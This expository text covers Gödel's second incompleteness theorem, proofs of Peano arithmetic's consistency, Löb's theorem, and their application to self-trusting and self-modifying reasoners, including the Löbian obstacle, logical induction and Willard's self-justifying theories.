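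When many terms are nested, correcting one guess can spoil another, so the method needs a proof that the guessing always ends. In 1928 Hilbert announced that his collaborators had proved number theory consistent, and that the proof for analysis, the theory of the real numbers, lacked only an elementary theorem. Two years later Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg. John von Neumann, who was in the audience, worked out the second theorem as a corollary and wrote to Gödel, who already had it. Von Neumann soon also found a counterexample to the guessing procedure.

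### Proofs as numbers

PA is about whole numbers, so it can express statements about proofs only if numbers represent them. Gödel used products of primes for this, but Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, prefers to read each string of symbols as a number, with one digit per symbol. For example, if the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4 represent 0, ′, + and =, the equation 0′ + 0 = 0′ has the code 1231412. If another digit separates the lines, a whole proof can be written as one number.

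A machine can check a proof line by line, and Gödel described such a checker in a chain of 46 definitions before computers existed. Arithmetic can express any such computation, so for a theory T there is a formula Proof(p, s) that is true exactly when p is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code s. If T has enough arithmetic, it proves every true numerical instance of this formula and disproves every false one.

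The *provability predicate* of T is the formula "there is a number p such that Proof(p, s)". Logicians write □A for this formula applied to the code of a sentence A, so □A means that T proves A. The consistency sentence Con(T) is "not □(0 = 1)".

### A sentence about its own provability

Gödel also needed a sentence that refers to its own code. The *diagonal lemma* supplies one. Given any formula P(x) with a free variable x, it yields a sentence D for which T proves "D if and only if P(the code of D)". The construction has three steps:

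1. Let d be the function that takes the code of a formula with a free variable, puts that same code in place of the variable, and returns the code of the resulting sentence.
2. Since d is computable, arithmetic can express the formula P(d(x)). Let b be the code of this formula.
3. Let D be the sentence P(d(b)).

By definition, d(b) is the code of the sentence that results from putting b into the formula with code b. That sentence is D, which is P(d(b)). Oberhoff compares this to running a program on its own source code.

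If P means "T does not prove the sentence with this code", the lemma gives the *Gödel sentence* G, for which T proves "G if and only if not □G". The lemma guarantees only that G and "not □G" have the same truth value, which is all the proof needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns against taking too literally the common description of G as stating its own unprovability.

### The theorem and its proof

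Gödel only outlined his proof of the second theorem and promised the details in a sequel, which he never wrote. Hilbert and his assistant Paul Bernays published the first full proof in 1939. Martin Löb later simplified their assumptions about the provability predicate into three *derivability conditions*, which hold for all sentences A and B:

- **D1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **D2.** T proves: if □(A → B), then if □A, then □B.
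- **D3.** T proves: if □A, then □□A.

The arrow means "if … then". D1 holds because every proof of A has a number as its code, and T can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of A. D2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B, and T can prove that this always works. D3 requires T itself to carry out the argument for D1. For PA, this takes about a dozen pages of tedious work, according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of Schwarz's course text.

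*Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* has four hypotheses. T is consistent, an algorithm can list its axioms, it contains enough arithmetic, and Con(T) uses a standard provability predicate, one that expresses provability in T and satisfies the three conditions. If all four hold, T does not prove Con(T). The proof starts from the Gödel sentence:

1. T proves: G if and only if not □G. (Diagonal lemma)
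2. T proves: G → (□G → 0 = 1). (From 1)
3. T proves: □(G → (□G → 0 = 1)). (From 2 by D1)
4. T proves: □G → □(□G → 0 = 1). (From 3 by D2)
5. T proves: □G → (□□G → □(0 = 1)). (From 4 by D2)
6. T proves: □G → □□G. (D3)
7. T proves: □G → □(0 = 1). (From 5 and 6)
8. T proves: Con(T) → not □G. (From 7, since Con(T) is "not □(0 = 1)")
9. T proves: Con(T) → G. (From 8 and 1)

Now suppose that T also proves Con(T).

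10. T proves: G. (From 9)
11. T proves: □G. (From 10 by D1)
12. T proves: not □G. (From 10 and 1)

Lines 11 and 12 contradict each other, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove Con(T).

The important step is line 8, where T proves that if T is consistent, then G has no proof in T. This is half of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, so Gödel's reasoning about T can be carried out within T. T lacks only the premise that it is consistent.

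The argument is well established. Popescu and Traytel formalized both theorems in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs, in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*. Grobner (2026) notes in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* that the argument doesn't need D3 if the consistency sentence is changed slightly, a trick due to Robert Jeroslow.

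### What the hypotheses exclude

An inconsistent theory proves everything, including Con(T), so the theorem has to assume that T is consistent. It also assumes that an algorithm can recognise T's axioms, because otherwise there may be no formula that expresses "T proves A". For example, if every true sentence of arithmetic is an axiom, the theory is consistent and proves every arithmetical truth, but nobody could check a proof in it because no algorithm can recognise its axioms.

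"Enough arithmetic" usually means at least *primitive recursive arithmetic* (PRA), a theory much weaker than PA that allows induction only for properties one can check by calculation. PA and the usual set theories easily meet this requirement. Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction, is strong enough for the first theorem but cannot prove line 8. Logicians have proved a version of the second theorem for it, though they disagree about whether a theory this weak can really express consistency.

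The requirement of a standard provability predicate is easy to overlook. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined an alternative, under which a sentence counts as provable if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code proves its negation. For a consistent theory, the same sentences are provable under both definitions. But under Rosser's definition a sentence and its negation can never both count as provable, because whichever has the proof with the smaller code disqualifies the other. As Oberhoff points out, every theory is "consistent" in this sense, even an inconsistent one, and PA can prove it of itself. Similarly, a firm's ledger program would always find the books consistent if it were told to ignore any error that contradicts an earlier entry.

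The derivability conditions exclude Rosser's predicate but allow others that have nothing to do with proof. The formula x = x satisfies all three conditions, though it is true of every sentence, provable or not. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) therefore argues that the theorem should concern predicates that intuitively express provability.

### What a proof from inside would be worth

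Someone who doubts that T is consistent can dismiss a proof of Con(T) from T's own axioms without appealing to Gödel's theorem, because an inconsistent T would prove Con(T) too. Chow (2018) makes the same point in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* about a system that proves its own consistency, and calls it "obvious, even without Gödel's theorem" that every proof has to take something for granted.

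Gödel's theorem makes the proof worse than useless as evidence that T is consistent. If T is consistent and meets the theorem's other hypotheses, T contains no proof of Con(T). The likelihood ratio of such a proof is therefore 0, not just at most 1, as it would be for a ledger program's "compliant" report if only broken programs could print one. The colleague's proof thus shows that T is inconsistent, and lines 10 to 12 show how to turn it into an explicit contradiction.

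The theorem defeated Hilbert's plan even though the plan did not require any theory to prove its own consistency. If a theory cannot prove its own consistency, a weaker theory cannot prove it either. PA proves everything that PRA proves, so if PRA proved the consistency of PA, PA would prove it too and would therefore be inconsistent. Similarly, PA cannot prove the consistency of the much stronger theory ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, unless ZFC is inconsistent.

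This leaves open whether every finitary method is weaker than PA. In 1931 Gödel and Bernays both thought that some finitary methods might not be formalisable in the theories concerned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians have almost universally accepted since about 1934 that all the methods Hilbert's school had counted as finitary before Gödel can be formalised in PA. The remaining hope was to find a trustworthy method that went beyond PA.

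### Proving PA consistent from outside

Some mathematicians have seriously doubted that PA is consistent. In 2010 Vladimir Voevodsky, a winner of the Fields Medal, said in a lecture that he suspected someone might find a contradiction in it. About a year later Edward Nelson of Princeton announced that he had found one, even in a small part of PRA. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao each soon spotted a fatal error, and Nelson withdrew the claim but said that the consistency of PA remained an open problem.

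By ordinary mathematical standards, the consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA) is settled. Chow gives the usual proof, which can be formalised using only a small part of ZFC. The whole numbers satisfy all the axioms of PA, and the rules of inference preserve truth, so everything PA proves is true of the whole numbers. A contradiction can't be true of anything, so PA does not prove one.

The weakness of this proof is that it assumes much of what a sceptic about PA doubts. It assumes that every sentence in the language of PA is either true or false of the whole numbers, however many times "for all" and "there exists" alternate in it. Voevodsky objected that no computation can settle some of these sentences. Someone who shares his worry will want a proof that doesn't rely on this assumption.

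### Gentzen's proof

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen published a proof that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent. He gave each proof in PA a weight and showed how to turn any PA proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller weight. Repeating this step would make the weights decrease forever. These weights cannot do so, and therefore PA does not prove a contradiction.

If the weights were whole numbers, the last step would be obvious, since a sequence that starts at n can decrease at most n times. Gentzen needed more complicated weights, which Zach introduces through pairs of numbers. One pair is smaller than another if its first number is smaller or, when the first numbers are equal, if its second number is smaller. A decreasing sequence can therefore go from (2, 1) to (1, 1,000,000). The second number can rise only when the first falls, which can happen at most twice in this sequence, and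 between those falls the second number can only decrease. The sequence must therefore end, although nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

Gentzen's weights extend this idea further. Chow describes them as lists within lists. The smallest weight is the empty list, [ ]. Every other weight is a finite list of weights, none of them larger than the one before it. The larger of two lists is the one with the larger member at the first place where they differ. If one list is the beginning of the other, the shorter list is smaller. A list of n empty lists behaves like the number n, while [ [ [ ] ] ] is larger than all of these because its first member, [ [ ] ], is larger than [ ]. A decreasing sequence starting at [ [ [ ] ] ] could drop to a list of a million empty lists, but would then have at most a million steps left. Deeper nesting gives far larger weights. Set theorists use the infinite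 number ε₀ (epsilon-zero) to measure the length of the whole ordering, but each weight in it is a finite string of brackets.

The proof assumes PRA and induction along these weights, which says that no sequence of them decreases forever. This assumption goes beyond PA, which can prove that sequences end for any fixed depth of nesting but not for all depths at once. Gentzen showed that PA can prove that if induction along all the weights holds, then PA is consistent. If PA could also prove that this induction holds, it would prove its own consistency.

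In another respect Gentzen assumed less than PA. His proof uses induction only for properties that can be checked by calculation, whereas PA allows it for every property its language can express, including those with many alternating quantifiers. So neither theory contains the other, and a theory can prove PA consistent without containing PA. By a different measure Gentzen's theory is stronger, because one can translate PA into it but not the reverse, assuming that PA is consistent.

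Whether the proof would have satisfied Hilbert depends on how one knows that the weights cannot decrease forever. Gentzen thought this principle indisputable, and Gaisi Takeuti later tried to justify it by finitary reasoning. William Tait argued that the limit of finitary reasoning is far below ε₀. In Zach's view, the weights are finite objects and comparing them is a finite task, but it is doubtful that finitary methods alone can show that every descent ends. Gentzen's proof thus gives a reason to believe that PA is consistent to anyone who is surer that every descent ends than they are of PA's unrestricted induction, but not to someone who doubts both.

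### The ladder of consistency statements

A simpler way to prove Con(PA) is to add it to PA as an axiom. The new theory, PA₁, proves in one line that PA is consistent, but by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Adding Con(PA₁) gives PA₂, which proves the consistency of PA₁ but not its own, and so on.

Combining all the theories PA₁, PA₂, PA₃ and so on does not help, because an algorithm can still list the axioms of the combined theory, so the theorem applies. More directly, a proof uses only finitely many axioms, so any proof that the combined theory is consistent would already be a proof in one of the numbered theories, say PA₇. Since PA₇ is part of the combined theory, and is consistent if the combined theory is, PA₇ would then prove its own consistency. The sequence can continue past the combined theory through the infinite ordinals, but not indefinitely,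 because eventually the language can no longer describe the earlier theories.

Nobody who doubts PA will find PA₁ more convincing, since any contradiction in PA is also a contradiction in PA₁. People who accept PA₁ do so because they already think that PA is sound. *The Unprovability of Consistency* quotes a 1951 lecture in which Gödel concluded from this that someone contradicts himself if he claims to perceive that certain axioms are all correct and also believes that they contain all of mathematics. Anyone who perceives that the axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, and their consistency is a mathematical truth that does not follow from them.

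One can also add the opposite axiom, "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is the new theory, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA. The new theory still proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that the new theory itself is inconsistent. It proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but it also proves, for each particular number, that this number does not. PA alone proves each of these particular statements, and Sergei Artemov has argued that together they express consistency better than the single sentence Con(PA) does.

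A theory that proves its own inconsistency is unsound, because either it is inconsistent or it has proved something false. But its unsoundness does not produce a contradiction, and PA cannot refute the added axiom, ¬Con(PA). Mathematicians prefer Con(PA) because they think the axioms of PA are true of the whole numbers, a belief they did not get from a proof in PA.

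## Can a reasoner prove that its own proofs can be trusted?

The belief that PA is sound is stronger than the belief that it is consistent, which means only that PA does not prove 0 = 1. The *reflection principle* for a theory T is the statement that whatever T proves is true. No formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, so logicians write the principle as a list, with one instance, □A → A, for each sentence A, where □A means that T proves A.

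Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof of the instance for 0 = 1. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that a reasoner can prove the other instances only for sentences that it can prove anyway. It therefore cannot establish that its proofs are reliable even within a limited subject, such as prime numbers.

### Löb's theorem

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, recounts that Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Henkin asked about a counterpart of the Gödel sentence, a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. On the face of it, H could be true and provable or false and unprovable. Löb's theorem settles the matter:

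If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

T proves □H → H, since the two halves are equivalent, so T proves H.

The theorem needs enough arithmetic and a standard provability predicate, as Gödel's does. For a concrete P, take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It seems harmless to claim that if T proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. Suppose that T proves this claim. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then Goldbach's conjecture is true", and the derivability conditions D1 to D3 do the rest:

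1. T proves: L if and only if (□L → P). (Diagonal lemma)
2. T proves: □(L → (□L → P)). (From 1 by D1)
3. T proves: □L → □(□L → P). (From 2 by D2)
4. T proves: □L → (□□L → □P). (From 3 by D2)
5. T proves: □L → □□L. (D3)
6. T proves: □L → □P. (From 4 and 5)
7. T proves: □P → P. (The assumption)
8. T proves: □L → P. (From 6 and 7)
9. T proves: L. (From 8 and 1)
10. T proves: □L. (From 9 by D1)
11. T proves: P. (From 8 and 10)

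The argument uses no facts about prime numbers. Anyone who proved in T that T is reliable about Goldbach's conjecture would have proved the conjecture without examining any even numbers. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, makes the same point with the Riemann hypothesis, which was open when he wrote. If the hypothesis were false, a proof in Peano arithmetic that Peano arithmetic is reliable about it would lead to a proof of a falsehood.

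Gödel's second theorem follows when P is 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the assumption □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to "not □(0 = 1)", which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), it proves 0 = 1.

The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial. If T proves P, it also proves □P → P, because an "if … then" sentence follows from its second half. Together with Löb's theorem, this means that T proves its own reliability about exactly the sentences it already proves. T can give this assurance about Goldbach's conjecture, for example, only if it proves the conjecture, and then the assurance adds nothing to the proof. According to Ahrenbach, the logician Raymond Smullyan called reasoners of this kind modest, because they are confident in the particular beliefs they have proved but not in their beliefs generally.

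### Statements that a proof makes true

Real programs read only proofs of limited length, and for any particular P, T can prove "if P has a proof of at most a million symbols, then P". Either there is such a proof, which establishes P, or T can go through every string of up to a million symbols and confirm that none of them proves P, though nobody could carry out that search.

A single argument that covers every length would be more useful, and Critch showed that a version of Löb's theorem applies to such an argument. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states the result as follows. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and suppose a theory proves that, for every large k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then p(k) has such a proof for every k above some threshold. The paper also shows that one concrete proof system meets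 the requirements Critch assumed.

Critch's application is a game in which two programs that can read each other's code each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

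FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself when k is large, although each program seems to be waiting for the other and one would expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first. Let p(k) be the statement that both programs cooperate. If p(k) has a short enough proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. This reasoning is itself provable, so the bounded theorem implies that p(k) has a short proof when k is large, and the programs cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that a computer has since checked a proof of this kind of cooperation.

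FairBot can rely on a proof about itself because finding the proof makes it cooperate. By contrast, a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would not make the conjecture true, and an audit program's report would not make a ledger balance.

### An agent that wants to approve its successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI agents that can rewrite their own code or build a replacement, and that act only on proof. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed such a design, the *Gödel machine*, in 2003. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes it as rewriting parts of itself once an internal search has found a proof in favour of the change.

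Suppose that an agent, the parent, performs an action only after proving in T that the action will achieve a goal G. It is considering whether to build a successor that uses the same theory and the same rule. Let b be some action that the successor might take. The parent reasons as follows:

1. By reading the successor's code, it proves: if the successor does b, then T proves "if the successor does b, then G".
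2. It wants to prove: if the successor does b, then G.
3. To get there from line 1, it needs to know that if T proves "if the successor does b, then G", this sentence is true.

Line 3 is an instance of the reflection principle for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only if T also proves, without relying on the successor's reasoning, that b would achieve G. The parent would have to find such a proof for every action the successor might take, which would leave little need for a successor. This difficulty is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

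The approval succeeds if the successor uses a weaker theory. Let R₁ be PA together with every instance of the reflection principle for PA, let R₂ be R₁ with every instance for R₁, and so on. A parent that uses R₃ can complete line 3 for a successor that uses R₂. That successor can approve one that uses R₁, which can approve one that uses PA. Each successor therefore has a weaker theory than its parent, even though the agent set out to improve itself, and someone has to decide at the start how many replacements there will be.

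Adding an axiom to T stating that the enlarged theory is sound does not avoid this problem. The enlarged theory would prove □P → P for every P, and so, by Löb's theorem, it would prove every P. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive strength. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, calls these constructions clever but nonstandard in flavour, and thinks the nonstandard flavour is probably unavoidable.

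Researchers call the general problem *tiling*. In *Seeking Collaborators*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski explains that a set of properties tiles if, when an agent and its successor both have them, no self-modification will change them. Because of the Löbian obstacle, the property "acts only on proofs in T" does not tile in any straightforward way.

### News that a machine cannot use

Weaver describes a simpler case, in which nobody has to approve a successor's actions. A machine M reasons in a theory S and may perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. To save time, M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in S. The assistant then reports that it has proved A.

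M cannot act on this. It knows that S proves A, but its permission depends on A itself, and it needs the reflection principle to infer A from that fact. It therefore has to fetch the assistant's proof and check every line, even though it already knows what the result will be. M has the same problem with its own work. There may be a short proof that S proves A even though the shortest proof of A itself is astronomically long, in which case M can never use its permission.

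Changing the rule so that a proof of "S proves A" also permits the action deals with both of these cases, but Weaver gives two others that it does not cover. In one, M proves "either A is true or S proves A". A proof of either half would permit the action, but M may not be able to prove either half on its own.

In the other, the permission depends on a statement about all numbers. M may be able to prove that S proves each instance without being able to prove the general statement. An example is "the number g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". If g doesn't code such a proof, a calculation confirms it. If g does, then S is inconsistent and proves everything, including this sentence. So S proves that each instance is provable. If M could always infer the general statement from this, it would prove the consistency of S, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

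A more drastic rule would let M delete every mention of provability from what it has proved and act on the rest. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Deleting the mentions of provability leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent".

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver's own solution adds a predicate, "is assertible", meant to apply to sentences that someone has a perfect justification for asserting. One axiom, *capture*, allows the step from A to "A is assertible". Weaver leaves out the opposite step, *release*, because adopting it would mean endorsing all proofs at once, including those that use release.

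Leaving out release also blocks a paradox. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be both assertible (by capture) and not assertible, so L is false. With release, L would be true if it were assertible, so L is not assertible. But that is equivalent to L, which we just showed to be false. Without release, the argument stops at the harmless conclusion that L is false. Weaver also has to give up the assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false, since that would cause a separate problem.

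The resulting system proves that everything it proves is assertible. One axiom makes the other axioms assertible, and the rules of inference preserve assertibility. The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible, but not that it is consistent. Weaver then changes the machine's instructions so that "A is assertible" permits whatever A permits. When the assistant reports a proof of A, M can conclude that A is assertible and may then act. The same rule handles the other three cases.

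M still has no evidence that its theory is sound. Weaver proves that if the arithmetical theory S from which the system starts is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence and never proves that one is assertible. The soundness of S has to be assumed from outside the system, and assuming only that S is consistent isn't enough. If S is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and therefore that every sentence is, so M may take any action. This system also proves that everything it proves is assertible, just as a system built on a sound theory does, so that proof isn't evidence that S is sound. M can act on its assistant's reports because whoever wrote its instructions decided to trust S.

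Approving a successor remains harder, because the parent must endorse in advance every judgment the successor might make. Weaver suggests forbidding the successor to act, so that it only supplies proofs. If the successor must act, he proposes using an endless list of unspecified numbers, in which κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. The first agent must show that the goal's achievement is assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that …"), the second κ₂ times over, and the extra layer lets each agent approve the next. No sequence of actual whole numbers decreases forever, but the equations never produce a contradiction, because a proof can use only finitely many of them.

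### Dropping one of Löb's conditions

Ahrenbach studies the problem in logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers and game theorists use to model rational agents. The usual logics of knowledge contain the truth axiom, "if the agent knows A, then A", which is the reflection principle with "knows" in place of "proves". They also contain *positive introspection*, which corresponds to D3: if the agent knows A, it knows that it knows A. If the agent can also consider sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's theorem applies to its knowledge, so the agent knows every sentence, including false ones.

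Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop positive introspection, so that an agent may know something without knowing that it does. He thinks this is realistic for people anyway. His agents believe a sentence only if, from their point of view, they might know it.

Dropping introspection blocks the proof of Löb's theorem, but it does not block a shorter argument that never uses introspection, a form of the knower paradox. Let N be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know N". If the agent knew N, then N would be true by the truth axiom, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know N. This conclusion is N itself, so the logic has proved N. Ahrenbach keeps the rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent also knows N, which is a contradiction. Avoiding it would require also weakening the truth axiom or that rule, or else excluding self-reference, which Ahrenbach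 is unwilling to do for agents that resemble people. A machine that reasons in PA cannot drop D3 anyway, since D3 is a theorem about PA's provability predicate.

### Trust by degrees

A reasoner that uses probabilities can trust itself to some extent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day, while a slower process proves theorems. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices against which no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

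Their self-trust theorem concerns what the reasoner believes today about its probabilities on a later day. For each day n, choose a sentence φₙ, a threshold pₙ and a later day f(n), by rules that are not too hard to compute. Let Xₙ be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Let Wₙ be 0 if the reasoner's probability for φₙ on day f(n) is no higher than pₙ, 1 if it is higher by more than some small margin, and something in between if it falls within the margin. Write Eₙ for the reasoner's expected value on day n. The theorem is

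Eₙ(Xₙ × Wₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Wₙ),

where ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right, but by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. Roughly, if one asks the reasoner how likely φₙ is, supposing that it will later give φₙ a probability above 95%, it will answer at least 95%, even if it now thinks φₙ unlikely.

The theorem needs the margin because of sentences such as "on day f(n), my probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later probability turns out to be 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, and today's reasoner can work that out. Deferring to the later self would then be wrong, so the theorem would be false with a sharp threshold. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the margin as giving the reasoner only limited-precision access to its future beliefs.

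The theorem guarantees nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that one could set every probability on day 23 to zero and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. The theorem also provides little information about circumstances that the reasoner considers less and less likely, because both sides of the inequality then approach zero. The authors call their algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

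Logical inductors also learn to trust the theory T that supplies their theorems, if T is consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability that T has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. Its probability that T has no such proof of any length converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. A program that presumed every theory consistent until it saw a contradiction would do as well on proofs of bounded length. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it would keep presuming inconsistent theories consistent for a very long time, whereas a logical inductor learns to distrust them, often well before anyone could find the contradiction. Because the inductor's confidence would have been lower if T were inconsistent, it is evidence for T's consistency in a way that a proof of Con(T) in T could never be.

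### Agents that do not wait for proof

A natural objection is that the whole problem comes from an artificial rule. People act on proofs without first proving that their reasoning is sound, and engineers rarely have proofs at all. An agent could just believe that its theory is sound and continue working.

If an agent acts on the belief that its theory T is sound, it is in effect using a stronger theory, T plus "T is sound". It can then trust successors that use T, but not successors that also act on that belief, so it still can't approve an agent like itself.

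A reasoner that gives up proof avoids Löb's theorem, but it then needs another way to decide when to trust its reasoning. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study the estimates that mathematicians make when they have no proof. For example, a number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If one treats "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes below N that differ by two, and infinitely many in all. Most mathematicians find this persuasive. But the same reasoning gives, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, and the estimate has to be revised once one notices that one number in each such pair is even. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good method for such estimates should have, and know of no method that has them all.

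Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give a similar reply in *Understanding Trust*. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not affect agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not prove that such agents would keep their properties when they modify themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything. An earlier post, *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*, noted that no such result, called a tiling theorem, was known for this theory.

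The theorem's assumptions are strong. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript that tries to weaken them, the theorem shows that an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its initial probabilities are coherent and it is logically omniscient. A logically omniscient agent already knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it avoids the hard part of the original problem, which was relying on a successor to prove things.

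Demski has since relaxed a different assumption. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he explains that the first paper treated self-modification as a separate class of actions whose effects are known and certain. In a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, any action may disrupt the agent's own computation. He calls this an incremental improvement. In *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers replace exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

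According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, Demski's current project returns to logical induction, which does not assume omniscience. The project represents the progress of human science and philosophy with one inductor and the progress of AI with another, to study when one should trust the other.

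## Which theories do prove their own consistency, and what is the proof worth?

By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory T that contains enough arithmetic cannot prove Con(T), the standard sentence stating that T is consistent. Some theories do prove their own consistency, but they contain less arithmetic, define proof differently or state consistency differently. Such a proof is evidence of consistency only if an inconsistent theory would be less likely to have one.

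### Arithmetic without multiplication

An easy way to make a theory prove its own consistency is to add its consistency as an axiom. Adding Con(PA) to PA is not enough, because Con(PA) concerns only PA, not the enlarged theory. But the diagonal lemma allows an axiom to refer to itself, so one can add a sentence stating that there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the old axioms together with this sentence. The enlarged theory then proves its own consistency in one line. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, points out that one can do this to any theory, but the result is usually inconsistent. PA with such an axiom is inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem.

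Willard calls a theory *self-justifying* if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent. He found such theories by weakening arithmetic. In PA, multiplication is *total*, meaning that any two numbers have a product. Willard's theories instead use operations such as subtraction and division, which never give a result larger than their largest input. They can still express "x × y = z" as a relation between three numbers, and can prove that 7 × 8 = 56, but they don't have an axiom that multiplication is total, and in general they cannot prove that it is.

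Without multiplication, a theory cannot prove that very large numbers exist. Starting from 2, ten doublings reach 2,048, while ten squarings reach a number with 309 digits. Codes of proofs grow as they do under squaring, since joining two strings of symbols roughly multiplies their codes. To carry out the proof of Gödel's theorem, a theory has to show that whenever there is a proof of A, there is also a longer proof that A is provable. If it cannot show that there are numbers large enough to code the longer proof, it cannot complete the diagonal argument.

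How much arithmetic a theory must give up to prove its own consistency depends on the kind of proof its consistency statement covers. Most textbooks use *Hilbert-style* proofs, which are lists of lines where B may follow from A and A → B. Several of Willard's theories prove that they have no Hilbert-style proof of 0 = 1, but they lack even the axiom that every number has a next number. Others have that axiom and also guarantee that any two numbers have a sum, but they prove only that they have no *semantic tableau* proof of 0 = 1. A tableau proof of A assumes not-A and breaks it into simpler parts until every possible case contains a contradiction. Because it never uses the step from A and A → B to B, it can be vastly longer than a Hilbert-style proof of the same sentence. Logicians can show that the two methods prove the same sentences, but these theories are too weak to show it.

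Willard's theories can be improved only a little. He reports that results by Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others show that natural theories in which every number has a next number cannot prove their own consistency for Hilbert-style proofs. Willard showed that natural theories with an axiom stating that multiplication is total cannot prove their own tableau consistency. A few unusual theories derive the totality of multiplication as a theorem and still prove their own consistency for a third kind of proof, due to Jacques Herbrand. Within these limits, Willard's theories can be quite powerful. Many prove every theorem of PA of the form "every number has property P", where P can be checked by calculation.

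The self-referring axiom is no evidence that a theory is consistent, since an inconsistent theory with such an axiom also proves its own consistency in one line. Most theories with such an axiom are inconsistent, so someone who knew only that a theory contained one should be suspicious of it. The reason to believe that Willard's theories are consistent is his proof outside them, in ordinary mathematics. He describes the axiom as formalising "an almost instinctive form of faith" in a logic's own consistency, which he says is less than a full proof.

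### Rosser consistency

Another approach keeps all of arithmetic and changes what counts as a proof. Under Rosser's definition, a proof does not count if some proof of the negation has a smaller code. PA can use this definition to prove a kind of consistency for itself. In 2019 the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck applied the definition to the sentence 0 = 1 in a mailing-list post. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (Artemov, 2019) quotes the post. A theory is *Rosser consistent* in Heck's sense if every proof of 0 = 1 has a larger code than some proof of 0 ≠ 1.

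Every consistent theory with basic arithmetic passes this test, and even a very weak theory can verify that it does. One finds a short proof of 0 ≠ 1 and checks that none of the finitely many numbers smaller than its code codes a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code then doesn't count.

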